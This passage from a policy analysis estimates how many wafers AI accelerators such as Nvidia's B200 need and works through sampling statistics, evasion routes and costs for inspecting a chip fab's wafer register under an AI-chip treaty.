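A current AI accelerator needs more silicon than that. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, has estimated the manufacturing cost of Nvidia's B200, which has two dies of about 800 square millimetres. Epoch puts the die yield between 40 and 70 percent, most likely 60, and the packaging yield between 65 and 95 percent. Packaging yield matters because the dies in a failed package are lost. The number of wafers is therefore

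wafers = accelerators × dies per accelerator ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

In the methodology for its chip components dataset, Epoch AI assumes the outermost 3 mm of the wafer is unusable. This reduces the usable diameter from 300 mm to 294 mm, and the usual approximation then gives about 62 dies of this size per wafer.

| Case | Dies per accelerator | Die yield | Packaging yield | Wafers for 100,000 accelerators |
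|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round numbers | 1 | 70% | 100% | 2,400 |
| B200, high yields | 2 | 70% | 95% | 4,900 |
| B200, middle values | 2 | 60% | 80% | 6,700 |
| B200, low yields | 2 | 40% | 65% | 12,400 |

The middle values give about 15 B200s per wafer. That may be slightly low now, because Epoch reports that yields for this type of packaging improved through 2025.

Nvidia's next accelerator, Rubin, was moving into mass production by April, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026). Chiam and colleagues estimate that a quarter of the 437,000 3-nanometre wafers meant for smartphones in 2026 could instead make about 0.7 million Rubins. That is 6.4 per wafer, so 100,000 Rubins would need roughly 16,000 wafers. Rubin's two dies are very large, but their size alone can't explain such a low number per wafer. The estimate may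 allow for the processors and network chips in Rubin systems, which use the same family of processes, or for poor early yields. The B200 remains a reasonable basis for the example, since Chiam and colleagues expected its Blackwell generation to outsell Rubin in 2026.

The example fab could make a large share of the world's AI chips. Epoch estimates that accelerators from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon took about 10 percent of TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometre wafers in 2025. That comes to about 345,000 wafers, or 29,000 a month, based on Epoch's figures for TSMC's output.

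### Checking 300 wafers

Suppose 500 of the 50,000 wafers started in a month, or 1 percent, have a wrong or missing entry. An inspector who picks one at random has a 49,500 in 50,000 chance of picking a correctly recorded wafer. If that happens, the chance for the next wafer is 49,499 in 49,999. The chance that 300 wafers in a row are all correct is

(49,500/50,000) × (49,499/49,999) × … × (49,201/49,701) ≈ 0.049

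The inspector therefore finds at least one bad entry about 95 percent of the time. Since the sample is small compared with the total, using 0.99³⁰⁰ as the chance of finding none gives almost the same result.

Wendelberger, in *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification*, gives the general formula, which Los Alamos National Laboratory uses to check its nuclear material. If d of N items are bad and an inspector checks n of them, the chance of finding none is

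(N − d)! (N − n)! / [N! (N − d − n)!]

The sample needed hardly grows with the total. Wendelberger calculates that if 3 percent of items are bad, a sample of 99 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them, whether there are 15,000 items or 10 million. Similarly, about 300 wafers would be enough to detect bad entries if they made up 1 percent of the entries for all the new 300 mm wafers in the world. But 1 percent of a month's 8 million wafers is 80,000, enough for more than a million B200s.

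A treaty should therefore set the sample by the number of chips it wants to detect. The IAEA does something similar. According to Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, the agency bases its samples on the number of bad items that would yield enough nuclear material to matter. At the example fab, the results would be:

| Wafers with a bad entry | B200s they could make | Chance that checking 300 wafers finds one | Sample needed for 95% |
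|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 7,400 | 95% | 298 |
| 250 | 3,700 | 78% | 595 |
| 67 | 1,000 | 33% | about 2,200 |

These chances assume that inspectors recognise every bad wafer they pick. In their work on nuclear inspections, Aghara, Jarman and Joyce explain that detection depends on both the chance of selecting a bad item and the chance that the measurement then identifies it. If inspectors recognise only half of the bad wafers they examine, 500 bad wafers are as hard to find as 250 would be if they recognised every one, and the chance of detection falls to 78 percent.

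An inspector who picks serials from the register and looks for those wafers can find out whether any are missing from the building. To find wafers that are missing from the register, the inspector has to choose boxes and slots on the production floor and look up the serials of the wafers in them.

The fab must not be able to correct its records once it knows which wafers inspectors will check. When Los Alamos starts a count, it locks its accounting software so that nobody can enter a transaction. A fab can't stop production for a count, but it could send inspectors a copy of the register just before they announce the sample.

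Inspectors should also check everyone's credentials against names that the company submitted beforehand, as *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends. The paper describes an inspection at which one of the people later charged in the case posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm. In a fab, inspectors should watch the machine take the wafer out of its box, since an employee could otherwise bring them a different one.

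Some bad entries would be honest mistakes. If one entry in 1,000 is wrong by accident, a sample of 300 will contain at least one such error about a quarter of the time.

### Two wafers with the same serial

Copied serials are harder to find by sampling, because both wafers can have plausible records. Suppose a machine reads each wafer with probability p, and whether it reads one has no effect on whether it reads the other. It then reads both wafers in a pair with probability p². If there are m pairs, the chance of catching at least one is

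1 − (1 − p²)ᵐ

If the machine reads 10 percent of the wafers (p = 0.1) and there are 500 pairs, inspectors can expect to catch five, and their chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99 percent. If the machine reads 5 percent, that chance drops to 71 percent. A sample of 300 wafers from 50,000 has less than a 2 percent chance of catching a pair, although it has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of 500 bad entries.

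A good register improves these odds because a single reading can reveal a discrepancy. If the register lists K7Q20431WAB5 in lot P4M218 and the machine finds that serial in another lot, the inspector has something to investigate. With p = 0.1, the machine would read about 50 of the 500 copies. The fab's best defence would be to change a copy's recorded position just before the reading, so inspectors need the version of the register that the fab sent earlier.

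If one wafer of each pair is in an undeclared fab, inspectors have zero chance of reading it and so zero chance of catching the pair, even if they read every wafer in every declared fab. The declared wafer would have the right serial and an accurate history. Inspectors could learn about the copy only by finding the undeclared fab, or from finished chips if that fab had also copied the die IDs.

The fab could also keep copies out of the sample. The formula assumes that every wafer is equally likely to pass the reader, but a fab that knows which lots go to the reader can put the copies in other lots. Reading every wafer would prevent this at declared fabs, provided no wafer can leave the production floor without passing the reader.

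### Four ways around the register

Suppose the fab wants to make 500 wafers of AI chips that don't appear in its production figures. It would have to falsify its own lot records in each case, but these records come from a single company. Inspectors would also look at what other companies had recorded:

| Route | What the fab tells the register | Other company's record that would also have to be false |
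|---|---|---|
| False scrap reports | 500 production wafers broke | Receipts from the firm that takes the fab's scrap |
| A swap from test stock | 500 new wafers went to testing | The reclaim company's log |
| A colluding supplier | Nothing, because neither company lists the wafers | The supplier's shipping and production records |
| Unmarked wafers from outside the system | Nothing | None in the register |

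False scrap reports are the simplest route. The IAEA warns of the same method in nuclear plants, where an operator can use unverified discards to make the books balance. Inspectors who compare scrap from month to month should easily notice if the example fab normally loses 1,000 wafers in production and then reports 1,500. But if the fab has overstated its losses since the register began, the comparison won't show a change.

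A better safeguard is to make the fab keep its broken wafers until an inspector has seen them. Even 1,500 wafers weigh less than 200 kg. Because a third of the scrap entries would be false, inspectors could check eight wafers instead of 300 and still have about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false entry. The fab could try to substitute a broken test wafer with a copied serial, so inspectors could check whether the fragments have the circuit layers expected at the step where the wafer supposedly broke.

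In a swap from test stock, the fab would start 500 new wafers that it had recorded as test wafers. It could make up the shortage of test wafers by using its reclaimed wafers for longer. The 500 would be a fifth of the new test wafers for the month, so an inspector who asked to see 14 of that month's new test wafers would have about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one that was missing.

The fab might respond by marking old wafers with the missing serials, which takes only ordinary equipment. A thickness well below the supplier's figure could reveal this. The reclaim company's log might also list the same wafer under another serial, unless the fab reclaimed its own wafers.

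If the supplier colludes, its list of wafers shipped will match the fab's record of wafers received. The supplier could leave 500 wafers off its list, and a cryptographic commitment to the list would not reveal the omission. For a supplier shipping 2 million wafers a month, 500 is 0.025 percent of output, far less than normal variation in manufacturing losses. Inspectors could keep a similar balance at the supplier's plant, from slices cut to wafers shipped or rejected, but the supplier could then hide the 500 as rejects unless inspectors checked those too. If the supplier also refused to put treaty seals on the boxes, cameras at the fab's loading dock might show the delivery.

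At the fab, the chance of finding these wafers depends on their serials. If the serials aren't on any list, inspectors who checked 300 of the roughly 150,000 wafers on the floor would find at least one about 63 percent of the time. They would have to check about 900 to raise that to 95 percent. If the supplier had marked the wafers with serials from wafers it delivered elsewhere, inspectors would have to compare readings from different fabs to find them, or notice that the register placed a serial somewhere else.

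A supplier outside the treaty would not submit a list of serials. It could sell unmarked wafers, and the fab could write any serials it liked on them. Inspectors could still find these wafers in a declared fab by sampling the floor or reading every wafer on its way out. If the wafers went to an undeclared fab, inspectors would never read them, and the register would still be complete and correct for every wafer it covered. Inspectors would then have to rely on customs data, records of chipmaking machine sales and intelligence.

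All four routes lead to a packaging plant, so the fab would need either a contractor under the treaty that gives a false figure for the wafers it received or an undeclared contractor. Records of advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would be especially useful because AI chips use most of both. Epoch estimates that the four large designers took about 87 percent of TSMC's capacity for its main type of advanced packaging in 2025 and 90 percent of the HBM market by value, but 10 percent of TSMC's advanced wafers. An extra 7,400 B200s would need about 1.4 million gigabytes of HBM. Inspectors would have to cover other companies' packaging plants as well as TSMC's. Chiam and colleagues name several companies that can do similar work.

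### Hiding chips without hiding wafers

A fab could also leave the wafer count alone and understate its yield. Engineers often estimate yield with a formula that allows for defects occurring in clusters. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors* (2026) uses this kind of model, whose standard form is

Y = (1 + AD/α)^(−α)

where A is the area of the die, D is the average number of defects per unit of area, and a smaller α means stronger clustering. Take a die of 8 square centimetres and an α of 3, with 0.07 defects per square centimetre. The yield is then about 60 percent. With 0.09 defects, it would be about 52 percent.

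If the fab reported a defect rate of 0.09 when the true rate was 0.07, it would have between four and five undeclared working dies on every wafer. Across the 6,700 wafers needed for 100,000 B200s, it would have about 31,000 extra dies, enough for roughly 12,000 more accelerators after packaging losses. Every entry in the wafer register would still be correct. To hide the extra dies, the fab would have to falsify the results of wafer test, which show which dies work. Inspectors could repeat the test on a sample of wafers or count the good dies as they arrive for packaging.

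### Readings, data and staff

One sorter could do all the reading, with a second in case it broke down. If the fab read every new wafer on receipt, every production wafer at the start and every finished wafer before grinding, it would make about 152,000 readings a month. At the speed Bailey and Clark reported, this would take one sorter 152 of the roughly 720 hours in a month. The fab would probably want readers in several places, though, so that it didn't have to carry boxes across the building.

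Storage would cost even less. At five 100-byte entries per wafer, the fab would produce about 25 megabytes a month. A register of all new 300 mm wafers worldwide would grow by about 4 gigabytes a month, which would fit on an ordinary memory card.

Staff time would cost more. If one reading in 1,000 failed to match the register, the fab would have about 150 cases to resolve each month, or five a day. Some would need only a second reading, while others might hold up a production lot. If each manual check took ten minutes, checking 300 wafers could take 50 hours, or a little over three days for two inspectors. The sample of about 2,200 needed to detect 67 bad wafers would take them more than 20 working days. Inspectors might prefer to have a machine check every serial and to check by hand only the wafers with scrap, test or correction entries.

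Delay might be the main burden on the fab. An inspector who asks for a wafer from the middle of production interrupts its lot, and handling the wafer could contaminate it. Inspectors could reduce the disruption by checking wafers that were already going through a sorter, but this would work only if the fab couldn't choose which wafers went there.

### What a fab would have to reveal

Fabs could reasonably object that the register would reveal commercial secrets that a competitor or another government would want. The time between a wafer's start and its dispatch shows how fast the fab works, and scrap entries show how often its process fails. If the entries included customers' names, anyone with access could see how many chips each customer was ordering.

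Outsiders already know some of the totals approximately. Epoch estimates TSMC's wafer output by dividing the revenue TSMC reports for each process by an estimated price per wafer. For the 3-nanometre process in 2025, its quarterly estimates were 4 to 13 percent higher than those of the research firm SemiAnalysis. Yields and dies per wafer are less certain, because Epoch estimates them from public specifications, analysts' reports and news coverage. Fabs would therefore lose less by disclosing their monthly starts than their scrap and test results.

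One possible reply is to do most of the checking at the edge of the site. Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 INF Treaty, under which American and Soviet inspectors monitored former missile plants. Inspectors could weigh and scan vehicles leaving the plant, but could not enter the vehicles or the plant. For a fab, the equivalent would be a reader at each exit that scans only the back of the wafer, which has a serial but no circuit pattern. This would not require information about the customer, the design or the production steps.

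The fab could also keep the detailed records itself and send inspectors only dates and serials. Inspectors would then ask for the full histories of a few hundred wafers. Even that sample would reveal roughly how many wafers the fab scraps, because 300 random histories are enough to estimate a 2 percent scrap rate to within about 1.6 percentage points. The treaty could limit who sees the histories, but anyone who saw them could still make this estimate.

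Monitoring only the exits would leave gaps. Inspectors could not search the floor for unlisted wafers or check whether a supposedly broken wafer was still in production. They might also miss wafers that left through an undeclared exit or, if the fab did its own cutting, as loose dies. Scher and colleagues think that controls on the use of AI chips would probably need some combination of tamper-proof cameras, security features in the chips and inspectors on site. A fab that wanted to keep inspectors off the production floor would probably have to accept stricter checks on its deliveries, scrap and packaging.
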